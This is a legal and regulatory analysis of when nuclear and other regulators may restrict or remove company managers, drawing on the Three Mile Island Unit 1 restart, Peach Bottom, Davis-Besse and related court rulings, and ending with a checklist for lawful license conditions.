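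Commissioner Gilinsky objected strongly, contrasting the majority's concern for executives with its "microscopic examination" of junior staff's mistakes. He argued that people at the working level mostly do what their superiors expect. Commissioner Bernthal, who had voted with the majority, replied that nobody had produced evidence against either man. He also pointed out that they were in charge of another reactor, at Oyster Creek, which the NRC had allowed to run throughout, and it was hard to see why they would be fit to oversee that reactor but not Unit 1.

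Bernthal was right about the inconsistency, although the NRC could also have resolved it by scrutinizing Oyster Creek more closely. The majority had incomplete evidence, because five investigations were still open and the Justice Department had asked the NRC not to interview 43 people while the criminal case was pending. Commissioner Asselstine noted in his dissent, attached to the notice in Long's file, that NRC staff thought at least seven or eight people who might turn out to be involved would keep their jobs under GPU's plan.

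On May 24, 1984, the Appeal Board disrupted the timetable by sending the case back to the Licensing Board, in a decision known as ALAB-772. It thought the cheating might be a symptom of wider failures in training. The Licensing Board had relied on five outside experts who praised the training program before the cheating came to light, and those experts now had to be asked whether they still held that view. The Appeal Board also ordered hearings on possible falsification of leak tests at Unit 1 and on a telegram-like message that Dieckamp had sent to a congressman in May 1979. Dieckamp had written that there was no evidence that anyone had interpreted a sudden rise in pressure on the first day of the accident as a sign of damage to the reactor core.

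In February 1985, the commissioners voted three to two against holding any more hearings before restart, except to let the Licensing Board finish its work on training and on Dieckamp's message. For added assurance, they made two of the company's promises binding conditions and widened one of them.

| People or body | What GPU volunteered | What the NRC imposed in February 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 2's operators before the accident | None would operate Unit 1, except Ross | None could hold a responsible management or operational post at Unit 1 without the Commission's approval; the rule also covered shift supervisors, foremen and trainees on shift |
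| Exceptions | Ross | Ross; Brian Mehler, a former shift supervisor, could keep his job managing radioactive waste |
| Unit 2's senior managers before the accident | Nobody who had been a supervisor or manager at Metropolitan Edison would review or audit the plant while the investigations were open | The same bar as for operators, for the former vice president for generation, station manager, supervisor of operations and two heads of technical support |
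| Robert Arnold, president of GPU Nuclear | Moved to non-nuclear work | No condition naming him |
| Herman Dieckamp, president of GPU | Gave up the posts of chairman and chief executive of GPU Nuclear, but stayed on its board | No condition |
| GPU Nuclear's board | Three outside directors, who would form a safety committee with its own staff | The company had to keep the larger board and the committee unless the Commission agreed otherwise |

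The ban applied to Unit 2's operators as a group, whether or not they had each faked a test. This was harsh on anyone innocent, but it let the Commission allow Unit 1 to restart without first establishing who was guilty. The Commission planned to determine guilt in a separate proceeding, which would also cover people who had since moved to other nuclear plants.

### The vote to restart

On May 29, 1985, the NRC voted four to one to let Unit 1 restart. To allow this, it needed reasonable assurance of the company's competence and integrity. The commissioners readily agreed that Metropolitan Edison had failed six years earlier, but they had to decide whether GPU Nuclear's current managers were fit.

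The question of competence was fairly easy to answer. Of GPU Nuclear's twelve senior officers, eight had joined the GPU group since the accident, and three of the other four had never worked with Metropolitan Edison. The company had 435 managers, technical professionals and licensed operators working on Unit 1, compared with 127 before the accident. After rehearing the evidence, the Licensing Board had found the training program adequate earlier that month.

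The company's integrity was harder to judge. The Commission conceded that GPU Nuclear had at first been unwilling, in a few instances, to admit that its operators had cheated. It also accepted that the company had broken procedures during the cleanup of Unit 2, and that Richard Parks, a contractor's engineer who complained about this, had been harassed. It weighed these failings against the company's willingness to hire outside evaluators and follow most of their advice. It gave most weight to the lack of persuasive evidence that anyone then in charge of GPU Nuclear had personally done wrong.

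Asselstine, the lone dissenter, thought the Commission had misunderstood what it was supposed to test. He said it considered evidence of each new transgression separately, found that the company had moved the people responsible, and concluded that the problem was gone, without ever asking why the same company kept getting into trouble. He also argued that GPU Nuclear had improved mainly because it saw that further failures would delay the restart. As recent evidence, he cited the company's effort to show that its electrical equipment would survive an accident. NRC staff had told the commissioners that GPU Nuclear was the most difficult company they had dealt with on this issue.

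He also pointed out that the NRC's own investigators had not finished their inquiry into the leak tests at Unit 2 and that the grand jury's material was secret. The commissioners therefore did not know exactly who had taken part, or whether anyone above the first level of management was responsible. The category ban dealt with this problem for operators and holders of the five listed posts. For executives, the Commission had to rely on the prosecutor's statement and on its own view that people of their rank were unlikely to know the details of routine tests.

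The chairman, Nunzio Palladino, replied that the Commission had dealt with the company's failings one by one because that was how they had come to light. He denied that the changes in management were trivial. His point about timing was fair, but by then the Commission had seen all the failings and could have considered them together. Its staff had done so in July 1984, and wrote that if they had known about the pattern in 1981, they would probably have concluded that the company did not meet the safety standard. They still supported restart because they thought GPU Nuclear's later record and new leadership outweighed the pattern.

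Bernthal voted for restart but thought the Commission should have held more hearings first, for the sake of public confidence. In a nonbinding 1982 referendum, most voters in three nearby counties had opposed restarting the reactor. The Commission said it had considered their concerns, but Congress had told it to decide on the basis of safety.

The commissioners added two requirements to the restart. The company had to get the NRC staff's approval for a plan to raise the reactor's power gradually, and the staff had to watch the plant more closely than usual. The Commission imposed these because Unit 1 had been idle for six years, and said they did not reflect doubts about anyone's integrity. It rejected an earlier staff proposal to hold the reactor at 25 percent of full power until the new safety committee had proved itself. Asselstine would have held it there for at least six months, posted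 inspectors at the plant around the clock for a year, and kept Dieckamp, Ross and Mehler away from Unit 1 until each had been through a hearing. He also wanted the Commission to choose one of GPU Nuclear's directors, which would have been much more intrusive than vetoing a candidate.

In August 1985, the Licensing Board found that Dieckamp had a reasonable basis for believing what he wrote to the congressman. The Commission had already said it would not consider shutting the plant again even if the Board found against him.

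### What the Third Circuit decided

Pennsylvania, the Union of Concerned Scientists, Three Mile Island Alert and the Aamodts asked the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit to overturn the restart decision. They wanted the NRC to hold more hearings before it let the plant restart. The court ruled against them, two to one, in 1985. The ruling is weak precedent for the view that a regulator may decide who runs a plant, because none of the challengers objected to the NRC's restrictions on managers. GPU Nuclear, the party with the most obvious reason to challenge the restrictions, took part in the case on the NRC's side.

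The opponents' main argument was that the law entitled them to a hearing before the NRC amended a license. The court replied that the NRC had only lifted a suspension, which let the company use the authority it already had, and had not amended Unit 1's license. The court expressly left open whether the NRC would have to hold such a hearing before amending a license in an enforcement case.

Adams found this unconvincing, and he had a good point. The restart came with 155 conditions on equipment, training, emergency planning and management, and the company would have violated them if it had resumed operating as it had in 1979. The NRC had also told the court in its brief that it had "amended the license and allowed restart". But the majority thought it highly unlikely that the agency would amend a license without expressly saying so in the order.

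The court then considered whether the NRC had reasonably refused to reopen the hearings. The agency normally asks whether the request is timely, whether it raises a significant safety issue, and whether the new evidence might have changed the result. On the falsified leak tests, the NRC had asked whether the people probably responsible still held important jobs at Unit 1, and whether new staff and procedures made a repeat unlikely. It was satisfied on both points and concluded that the falsification no longer mattered to Unit 1's safety. Stapleton accepted this reasoning. He noted with apparent approval that the Commission could keep tainted operators away from Unit 1 "simply by imposing an additional condition".

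This reasoning gives a company in GPU's position a strong incentive to reassign the people under suspicion. It can then treat doubts about its honesty as a matter of history and avoid a public hearing on what those people did. The public may get a safer plant sooner, but it learns less about what went wrong. Adams rejected that tradeoff. None of the 155 days of hearings had dealt with the conduct for which the company was later criminally convicted. He wanted the court to require further hearings on the leak tests and on changes that GPU managers had made to an internal report about the accident, but not to keep the plant shut permanently.

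The two sides also differed on how far courts should defer to the NRC. The majority applied the usual test, under which a court may overturn an agency's decision only if it is arbitrary, capricious or unlawful. Adams accepted that courts should defer to the NRC on science, but argued that judges know at least as much as the agency about management integrity. His argument implies that courts should review the NRC's decisions about managers' character more closely than its technical decisions.

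Three Mile Island Alert also accused the Licensing Board's chairman, Ivan Smith, of bias. During the case, he had written to a federal judge to urge leniency for a Unit 2 operator convicted of cheating on licensing tests. The Third Circuit thought the letter showed poor judgment but did not disqualify him.

A court relied on the NRC's restrictions on managers and left them in place. It did not rule on whether the NRC could have imposed them on a company that refused, or on what the agency owed the people it had restricted.

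### Charles Husted

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to consider its obligations to an individual in the case of Charles Husted, a training supervisor. In its May 1984 decision, the NRC's Appeal Board referred to several of the operators implicated in the cheating by code letters, such as U, GG and VV, but it named Husted and Ross. It also imposed a condition that barred Husted from supervising the training of plant workers who do not need an NRC license.

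Husted was not a party to the case, so he had no right to cross-examine witnesses or offer evidence in rebuttal, although the outcome affected his career. He could not count on his employer to defend him. GPU wanted to restart a reactor that was costing it millions of dollars a month, and a restriction on one training supervisor was a small concession. Asselstine observed that the company had taken action against most of those involved in the cheating solely to reach a settlement with Pennsylvania, which then dropped its appeal.

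In February 1985, nine months after the Appeal Board's decision, the Commission recognized the problem and offered Husted the opportunity to request a hearing on the condition that barred him. He had to ask for the hearing, however, and the restriction was imposed before he could have one. The Commission also kept the matter outside the restart case, so the company could restart its reactor whether or not Husted cleared his name. The majority mentioned him only in a footnote to its long restart order.

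Husted was treated differently from the executives above him. The Commission accepted a prosecutor's statement as grounds to exclude Kuhns and Dieckamp from its later proceeding on the leak tests. Ross had testified before the Licensing Board five times, and the NRC's investigators examined his role separately before the Commission cleared him. All three held more important jobs than Husted, which was reason to examine them closely, but each had the company's support. A regulator that wants to name individuals in a license condition could avoid much of this unfairness by making them parties before it decides.

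### Six years of delay

GPU Nuclear estimated in May 1985 that each further month of closure would cost its customers $6.7 million and reduce its shareholders' earnings by about $5 million. The company was opposing a further delay at the time, so it had a reason to estimate high. Even so, the cost of staying closed helps explain why it volunteered so many changes that it might have contested.

Repairs and other safety questions, as well as the dispute over managers, kept Unit 1 shut for six years. In 1981 a corrosive chemical got into the reactor's cooling water and badly damaged the steam generators, which needed a new kind of repair. According to Asselstine, the company had only recently finished this work when the Commission voted. The NRC also had to settle questions about equipment and emergency planning. Its staff certified some of the electrical equipment on May 24, 1985, five days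 before the vote. A company with blameless managers would still have waited years to restart Unit 1, though probably fewer than six.

Besides changing its managers, the company increased the number of full-time employees working on Unit 1 from about 315 to 915, and the training staff at Three Mile Island from seven to 55. It built a training center with 15 classrooms, introduced a new maintenance system and started work on a replica of the control room for practice. The Commission ordered its staff to inspect the plant thoroughly after six months of operation and again after twelve, but those inspections could not separate the effect of the new managers from that of these other changes.

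## Other rulings on how far regulators may go

GPU accepted the NRC's restrictions on its managers, but other companies and executives objected, in disputes over industrial radiography, a Texas power plant, a university reactor, a racehorse, an Iowa bank and the painkiller OxyContin. Their cases raise four questions about a management condition: whether the regulator has the power to impose it, whether the managers' conduct bears on safety, what kind of hearing the regulator must provide, and whether the measure is proportionate and explained.

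### Does the regulator have the power?

Hamlin Testing Laboratories, a Michigan firm, used radioactive sources to examine equipment and materials, much as a hospital uses X-rays. In 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated nuclear materials before the NRC, refused to renew the firm's license. According to *Hamlin Testing Laboratories, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Thornton, 1966), the firm had let ten people work on the radiography without the approval its license required. Its log listed Mr. Hamlin as the user of the source at the Enrico Fermi nuclear plant, although unauthorized employees had used it. Some employees had also worked without the film badges that record exposure to radiation.

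A hearing examiner said the log entries were errors and the use of unapproved workers was a good-faith attempt to train them. He proposed renewing the license for a limited time, with conditions. The AEC overruled him. It found that the firm had broken the rules willfully and that Hamlin had answered AEC inspectors with "careful equivocation intended to mislead".

The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the refusal in 1966. Thornton explained that the AEC was entitled to weigh the evidence itself. The court had to accept the agency's conclusions if substantial evidence supported them, even if substantial evidence also supported the examiner's. The AEC could therefore reject the conditional renewal as too mild.

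The ruling in Hamlin's case gives a regulator solid ground for refusing to renew a license because of how the person in charge behaved. It gives less support for making that person's departure a condition of the license. An agency that may refuse a license can arguably also grant it on that condition. This is often a good argument, but it did not come up there.

Hamlin had dealt with the inspectors himself, but senior managers in a large company may be able to claim truthfully that they knew nothing. In 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide whether that ignorance counted in their favor. Houston Lighting & Power was building two reactors near Bay City, Texas, with Brown & Root as designer and builder. The NRC's *In the Matter of Houston Lighting & Power, et al* (1980) describes 12 investigations over two and a half years, which had found widespread violations and threats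 against quality inspectors. Two groups that opposed the plant alleged that some inspectors had played cards for four months because they were afraid to go out on the site.

Houston paid a $100,000 penalty and conceded that its managers' lack of detailed involvement had contributed to the problems. It also listed six "root causes", mostly concerning procedures, training and records. The commissioners wondered in a footnote whether these causes were symptoms of a more basic deficiency.

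The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) commissioners told a Licensing Board to decide early whether Houston Lighting & Power's competence and character ruled out an operating license. An Appeal Board later quoted their reasoning in *In the Matter of Houston Lighting & Power Company* (1985). Under that reasoning, a company could lose or be refused a license because it had left too much responsibility to its contractor or had failed to keep itself informed about the construction. Senior managers' ignorance is therefore no defense, which goes well beyond the NRC's later rule on deliberate misconduct. But the ruling concerns the company's license and gives the agency no direct power over the managers themselves.

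In both cases the agency used an express power to grant or refuse licenses. An order that a particular executive must leave usually relies on an inferred power, which a company can now challenge under *Loper Bright*. In that case, the government had required herring boats to pay for observers who monitored their fishing. The fisheries statute let the government put observers on boats, but it expressly required only a few other groups of boats to pay for them. The lower courts had deferred to the government's reading of the statute. The Supreme Court sent the case back to them without deciding who should pay.

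A company could similarly argue against a management condition that Congress expressly allowed bank regulators to dismiss directors, and would presumably have done the same for reactors or airlines if it had wanted to. The regulator could reply that courts may still give weight to an agency's reading if it is long-standing and consistent, and that the NRC has restricted individuals since the 1980s. Courts also still defer to agencies on questions of fact after *Loper Bright*, so a court today would probably accept the AEC's finding that Hamlin meant to deceive its inspectors.

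The company is therefore more likely to show that the regulator has no power to order anyone's replacement than to show that the regulator misjudged the person. A regulator can reduce the risk of such a challenge succeeding by using an express power wherever it has one, for example by refusing a renewal under a statute that mentions character.

### Does the managers' conduct bear on safety?

In the Texas case, the Licensing Board held that a character trait matters only if it has a "nexus", or link, to the standards a nuclear plant must meet. It therefore looked at how well Houston had complied with Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules, how the company had responded when it broke them, and how candid it had been with the agency and the other parties. The NRC's Appeal Board found no fault with this approach.

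Citizens Concerned About Nuclear Power, one of the groups opposing the license, then wanted the Board to judge Houston only on what it had done before the 1980 order. The Appeal Board replied that the commissioners had written only that these failings "could" justify a refusal. A licensing decision is largely a prediction, so it must consider what the company has since put right. By then Houston had replaced Brown & Root. But the Appeal Board accepted that some failings might be beyond repair. If an applicant deliberately lies to the NRC, the agency may lose so much confidence in the applicant that it can refuse the license for that reason alone.

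The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *In the Matter of Georgia Institute of Technology* (1995) concerned much older misconduct. In 1987, radioactive cadmium-115 caused a contamination accident at the university's research reactor in Atlanta. The NRC issued two suspension orders and a fine. Its investigators reached no firm conclusion about whether managers had punished employees for reporting safety problems, but found that the university had dismissed two radiation safety technicians partly for raising safety concerns with the agency. By November 1988, NRC staff were satisfied that the university had corrected the major deficiencies and could restart the reactor.

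When the university applied for a 20-year renewal in 1994, the campaign group Georgians Against Nuclear Energy (GANE) raised the accident again. It alleged that the reactor's director, Ratib Karam, had withheld information about it from the NRC, and that the safety officer who reported it was later demoted. The university replied that a renewal was the wrong time to discuss its management. NRC staff argued that they had closed the matter years ago and that GANE needed to point to something more recent.

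The commissioners rejected both arguments. They said that a renewal is a suitable time to consider a licensee's whole record, and that the staff's satisfaction could not bind members of the public who had had no chance to raise the issue at a hearing. But the hearing had to address whether the reactor's organization and staff at the time offered reasonable assurance of candor and willingness to follow the rules.

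The Nuclear Regulatory Commission called this a close question. GANE had a stronger case because Karam was still in charge, and it might not have got its hearing if he had left in 1990. The commissioners contrasted his continued role with Three Mile Island, where personnel changes had made six-year-old violations less significant.

A regulator that wants to rely on old misconduct should therefore act while the people responsible are still in their posts. Even a minor reorganization can raise doubts about whether a case should continue. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order (Effect of Organizational Changes on Contention 9)* (1995), the Licensing Board asked the parties whether some or all of GANE's complaint was moot because the university was replacing a vice president's post, which carried authority to shut down the reactor, with a dean's. The case was allowed to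 continue.

A manager's departure may even make things worse. GANE objected that the university's head of radiation safety reported to the director. Nicholas Tsoulfanidis, one of the university's own experts, told the Board that this arrangement seemed to work but had "the potential for errors, omissions and abuse", particularly if a less safety-conscious director took over. If he was right, a condition that only removed Karam could have increased the risk.

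### What hearing does the regulator owe?

Hamlin also complained that the AEC had not given the firm the notice and chance to comply that normally come before an agency withdraws a license. Thornton agreed with the AEC that refusing to renew a license is not the same as withdrawing it. The firm did get a hearing, but only after the AEC notified it of the refusal. This distinction gives regulators a reason to prefer short license terms, since they owe an operator less process when its license runs out than when they withdraw it. An agency can promise more in its own rules, as the explosives regulator has.

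The Constitution also requires minimum procedures, whatever the statute provides. The Supreme Court applied this requirement to a suspended license in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). John Barchi trained harness racehorses in New York. In June 1976, one of his horses tested positive for a drug after finishing second in a race. Barchi denied knowing about the drug, but state rules presumed that the trainer was responsible, and the state suspended him for 15 days without a hearing.

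The Court held that New York could suspend Barchi before giving him a hearing, because the state had a strong interest in honest racing and the test result gave it good reason to think he was at fault. But the state also had to offer him a prompt hearing once he was suspended, and its law did not guarantee one. The racing board could take up to 30 days after a hearing to reach a decision, so a trainer was likely to serve the whole 15-day suspension before learning that he should not have been suspended.

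Nine years later, in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed a much longer wait. In December 1986 a federal grand jury indicted James Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks. The FDIC suspended him the following month without first holding a hearing. The statute entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within another 60 days.

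The Court accepted that Mallen had a protected interest in his job, so the FDIC could not take it away without due process. But it found that a wait of up to 90 days was acceptable in his case. It considered how much the delay would harm him, why the government needed the time, and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake. The indictment was crucial to this last point because an independent body had already found probable cause to believe he had committed a crime. The Court also refused to strike down the statute for letting the FDIC decide whether to hear oral testimony.

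A regulator can therefore remove a manager from safety work before holding a hearing, but it needs evidence that someone outside the dispute would find persuasive. A laboratory result or an indictment will usually be enough, but an official's loss of confidence in the chief executive probably won't be unless the official can point to the facts behind it. The regulator should hold the hearing sooner when the evidence is weaker.

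Barchi and Mallen each received an order in their own name, so it was clear who was entitled to a hearing. The NRC also issued individual orders to Daniel McCool and James Bauer, whose cases reached its licensing boards in 1995 after it barred them from licensed work. Someone in Charles Husted's position, restricted by a condition in his employer's license, is worse off. *Mallen* suggests that the regulator owes him a hearing too, at least if the condition names him.

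The regulator's obligations to an executive are much less clear when his employer moves him out of his job after a hint from an official. The Constitution restrains governments, so a company can usually move its own executives without giving them a constitutional hearing. To get one, the executive would have to show that the government really made the decision, and there may be little evidence of that beyond a phone call.

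### Is the measure proportionate and explained?

*Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012) arose from the marketing of OxyContin. In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to a felony for misleading doctors about the drug's potential for addiction and abuse. Three of its executives, Michael Friedman, Howard Udell and Paul Goldenheim, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor. Prosecutors had to show only that the executives had been in a position to prevent or correct the fraud, not that they had known about it.

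The federal health department then barred them from Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health programs. After internal appeals, the ban was set at 12 years. These programs pay for so many prescriptions that a drug company would find it very hard to employ someone under such a ban.

The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia agreed, over one judge's dissent, that the statute let the department exclude them. The statute allows exclusion for misdemeanors "relating to fraud", and the court thought this covered executives who had been responsible for a company that committed fraud, even if they had taken no part in it. But the court rejected the length of the ban. The statute's starting point for such misdemeanors was three years, and the department had justified 12 years by citing earlier cases that involved felonies. The court called this arbitrary and sent the case back for a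 proper explanation.

The court did not rule that 12 years was too long. In American administrative law, proportionality mostly requires agencies to give reasons and to treat similar cases alike. The department might have been able to impose the same ban again if it could explain why these men were more like felons than like other people with misdemeanors.

The department was less successful with Howard Solomon, the chief executive of Forest Laboratories. In 2010 a Forest subsidiary agreed to pay more than $300 million and plead guilty to charges that included obstructing justice and illegally promoting an antidepressant for children. Nobody charged Solomon, but in April 2011 the department told him that it intended to exclude him under a provision that covers officers of a convicted company. If it had done so, Forest would have had to remove him or lose its federal customers.

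Forest and business groups objected strongly, and in August the department dropped the case. It told Solomon only that it had reviewed its file and the information from his lawyers. The episode is weak evidence about the law because no court ruled on it. But it suggests an agency may struggle to remove a powerful executive for something he is not accused of doing, even if the statute seems to allow it.

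The Georgia Tech case raised the same issue about organizational structure. The Licensing Board held 13 days of hearings in 1996. Robert Boyd, a former safety officer, testified that having the head of radiation safety report to the director was like "the fox guarding the hen house", but conceded that it was not an immediate danger to health. In its decision, which the NRC published in 1997, the Board agreed that separate reporting lines would be better.

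The Board still declined to require separate lines. Both arrangements were lawful, and according to NRC staff about 35 percent of research reactors used the one GANE disliked. The Board wanted a strong record showing that separate lines worked better and that the existing arrangement made the reactor less safe before it would order a change. It also refused to deny the renewal over the violations since the restart, none of which was serious enough to justify revoking a license. It suggested only that the university consider its structure when Karam retired that June.

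The Board was right to separate what it would have preferred from what it could require. But its test could be hard to meet before an accident, since an arrangement that works only because the current director is careful may produce no bad record until he leaves.

### Proper purpose and proportionality in Europe

British courts also ask whether a public body used a power for the purpose Parliament intended. A safety regulator that removed a chief executive because ministers disliked his politics would fail this test, even if he ran the plant badly. If the purpose is proper but the measure interferes with a protected right, the courts ask whether the measure is proportionate.

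The leading example is *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013). In October 2009 the Treasury barred Britain's financial sector from doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, to hinder Iran's nuclear program. The UK Supreme Court overturned the order by five votes to four. The majority accepted that the purpose was important, but saw no good reason to single out one bank when other Iranian banks posed much the same risk. A larger majority held that the Treasury should have given the bank notice and a chance to respond before making the order.

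The judges asked whether the aim was important enough, whether the measure was rationally connected to it, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and whether the measure struck a fair balance. EU law uses a similar test. This test is stricter than the American approach in *Friedman*, because a regulator can give full reasons and still lose. A British court might strike down a condition requiring a new chief executive if an independent safety officer would have protected the public equally well. However, the Treasury lost by only one vote, and judges often give regulators considerable discretion on safety.

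### A checklist for a lawful condition

A regulator that wants its condition to survive a challenge in court should be able to do the following:

1. **Name the power.** Quote the words in the statute that allow the condition. If they don't mention managers, explain why a condition about managers is a way of regulating the licensed activity.
2. **Set out the facts.** Describe what the managers did or failed to do, with the evidence. Failing to find out about a serious problem can count.
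3. **Show the link to safety.** Explain how the conduct affects the safe running of the activity or the regulator's ability to rely on what the company tells it.
4. **Look at the company as it is now.** Check who still holds which post and what the company has put right. If the fault lies in the reporting lines, change those.
5. **Hear the company.** Do this before the condition takes effect if possible. In an emergency, set a date for a hearing that comes soon enough to make a difference.
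6. **Hear the named person separately.** Send them the allegations and let them answer in their own right, even if the company has agreed to the condition.
7. **Explain why nothing milder would do.** Compare the condition with less intrusive measures and with what the regulator did in similar cases. If this case is being treated more harshly, give the reason.
8. **Say when it ends.** Give a date, or a test that the company or person can meet, and justify the length.

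## Management changes that regulators obtained without a hearing

Regulators rarely have to defend a management condition in court, because the company has usually changed its managers already. It may have acted on an order, a hint or its own judgment, and outsiders often can't tell which. A departure counts as ordered if a regulator's document requires a named person, or whoever holds a named post, to step down, and as volunteered if the company makes the change without such a requirement. Many departures fall in between, as when a regulator keeps rejecting a company's recovery plan until it includes new executives.

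### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in southern Pennsylvania. On March 24, 1987, the NRC received information that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Unit 2 was already shut down for refueling. On March 31, the agency ordered the company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty* (1987).

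The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, later read the company's interviews with its staff. In a letter that reached the NRC in January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote that witnesses had described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. The company had hired six General Electric engineers to help make its operators more professional. The engineers went to the NRC after complaining to the company without result.

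The company's inquiry also produced a third-hand report that an operator had twice had to wake an NRC inspector, according to *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* by Gutierrez (1987), an NRC lawyer.

The NRC had known for some time that the plant had problems. Thomas Murley, the head of its reactor office, told members of Congress in February 1988 that an inspector had seen an operator at the controls in June 1985 with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator said he had been pretending to sleep to fool the inspector. A year after that incident, the agency fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors and reported that management's involvement in improving operations was "not evident".

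According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the company had to submit a detailed plan for running the plant safely and get the agency to approve it. The shutdown order did not require the company to replace anyone. But the NRC had determined that all levels of plant management knew or should have known about the sleeping, so a plan that kept those managers in place was unlikely to succeed.

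The company submitted its first plan in August 1987. It blamed poor leadership at the plant, late training of replacement operators, and a culture that had not adapted to newer nuclear rules. It also admitted "slowness" by corporate management in recognizing how serious the problems were. But it listed new managers for the plant and none for headquarters. NRC staff stopped reviewing the plan in October because it did not deal with the company's inability to find and fix its own problems. In November the company reworded the admission to say corporate management had "failed to recognize" the problems. It also reorganized its nuclear departments but left most of the same executives in charge.

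Much of the pressure was private. Pate's letter recounts that the NRC's chairman and executive director met the company's chief executive privately in November 1986, months before the shutdown. On September 11, 1987, a senior NRC official telephoned a member of an industry panel advising the company. The official was worried that the plan blamed the operators for problems headquarters should have accepted responsibility for. The panel member passed this concern on to the company's senior managers the same day. Three days later, NRC chairman Lando Zech rebuked the executives in public. A spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give.

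INPO was blunter than the NRC had been in writing. In a letter, Pate told a committee of the company's board that shift superintendents, operators and the plant manager had lost their jobs or faced other measures, but "no one in the corporate organization appears to have been held accountable". He warned that operators would think the company had made them scapegoats. He also thought that the reorganization would achieve little, because the same managers would probably behave as before in their new positions, and that hiring one outsider to run the nuclear side would not be enough. He asked for copies to go to every director, the plant's co-owners, its insurer and the heads of the NRC.

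The company's president, John Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC on January 29, 1988, commenting that it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned on February 3, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, though the NRC later wrote that he had retired. In March the company announced that its chairman and chief executive, James Everett, would retire after the annual meeting in April. The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) names Joseph Paquette, who returned to the company from a Michigan utility, as their replacement.

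Corbin McNeill took charge of Philadelphia Electric's nuclear operations. He first came on loan from a New Jersey utility, and the loan was to last until the NRC approved the restart, according to the agency's *Philadelphia Electric Co. Realignment of Nuclear Management* (1988). He soon accepted a permanent job. His predecessor, John Kemper, stayed with the company and moved to finishing a reactor at its Limerick plant, but he still had influence over Peach Bottom. In October, he sat on the internal panel that judged the plant ready to restart, according to Philadelphia Electric Company's *Report on the Restart Review Panel's Assessment of Readiness for Restart* (1988).

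No NRC document required Austin or Everett to leave, so their departures were formally voluntary. But the NRC had set aside a plan that left headquarters unchanged, and the industry's safety body had then told the board that the new plan would fail under the same managers. In February 1988 the state's utility regulator also ordered Philadelphia Electric to cut its rates by $37 million a year until the plant could reopen. The NRC's refusal to approve a restart probably mattered most, since the rate cut depended on it, but nobody can say how long the two men would have stayed without Pate's letter.

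The NRC then assessed the plant's new managers individually. The company had promised to fill the senior posts with people with strong leadership and management skills, so the NRC could judge each appointee against that promise and its own guidance on education and experience. The vice president in charge of the site, Dickinson Smith, was a retired rear admiral with 25 years of naval nuclear experience. The plant manager, John Franz, came from Limerick, which had better ratings. The NRC approved both, along with all the others. The staff used almost the same sentence for each approval, which suggests that they had little to go on beyond a résumé. They gave more information about the team as a whole, reporting that seven of the plant's 16 most senior line managers came from outside the company and only three from Peach Bottom itself.

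The NRC's regional administrator also met the new executives and thanked them for expressing their "personal commitments" to safety and candor. The shutdown order gave the agency no veto over appointments, but its veto over the plan had much the same effect.

The company had also taken the shift superintendents off licensed duties, which ended their NRC licenses automatically, so the agency never had to consider revoking them. The NRC let the remaining operators keep their licenses but fined 33 present and former operators between $500 and $1,000 each. The remaining operators had been through a long retraining program and mostly admitted their part, and the staff thought management bore much of the responsibility for the climate in the control room. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*, the NRC had never fined individual operators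 before. It proposed the $1.25 million fine for the company but did not penalize the executives who had retired.

In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3–0 to lift the shutdown order. By then the closure had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The plant reopened with new executives and less comfortable control-room chairs, but 24 of its 39 control-room operators had worked there at the time of the shutdown.

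### The missing restart criteria

Opponents of the restart had wanted formal hearings, where they could have demanded company documents and questioned executives under oath, but they got public meetings instead. In *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, counted nine of these meetings. The GAO found the NRC's handling of Peach Bottom reasonable, which included a corrective plan, several inspections and independent reviews. But the NRC had no criteria for what it or a company should do after a shutdown.

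An earlier GAO report, from 1987, had found that the NRC also had no guidelines to warn companies when safety or management problems were serious enough for it to close a plant. A company like Philadelphia Electric therefore couldn't look up what would get its plant closed or reopened. It had to work out what the agency wanted from letters, meetings and secondhand phone calls.

GAO recommended that the criteria include at least four things: an approved corrective plan, inspections to check that the company had followed it, an independent review of the NRC's own work, and public participation. In March 1990, the NRC adopted guidelines that covered all four. These would have made the Peach Bottom process more predictable, but GAO's list did not mention managers, so a board could see every item met and still not know whether it had to replace its chief executive.

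### Davis-Besse

By 2002 the NRC had a written procedure for plants in long shutdowns. That March, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor. The plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, had already shut the plant down for refueling and inspection, so the NRC did not need to order it closed. A week after the discovery, the agency sent FirstEnergy a letter listing six commitments it had to meet before restarting the plant.

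According to the NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004), FirstEnergy had to preserve the damaged parts as evidence, find the root cause, check the rest of the cooling system for similar damage, and repair or replace the lid. It found a replacement at an unfinished plant in Michigan. An NRC oversight panel then added a restart checklist in August 2002 and revised it three times as new problems emerged.

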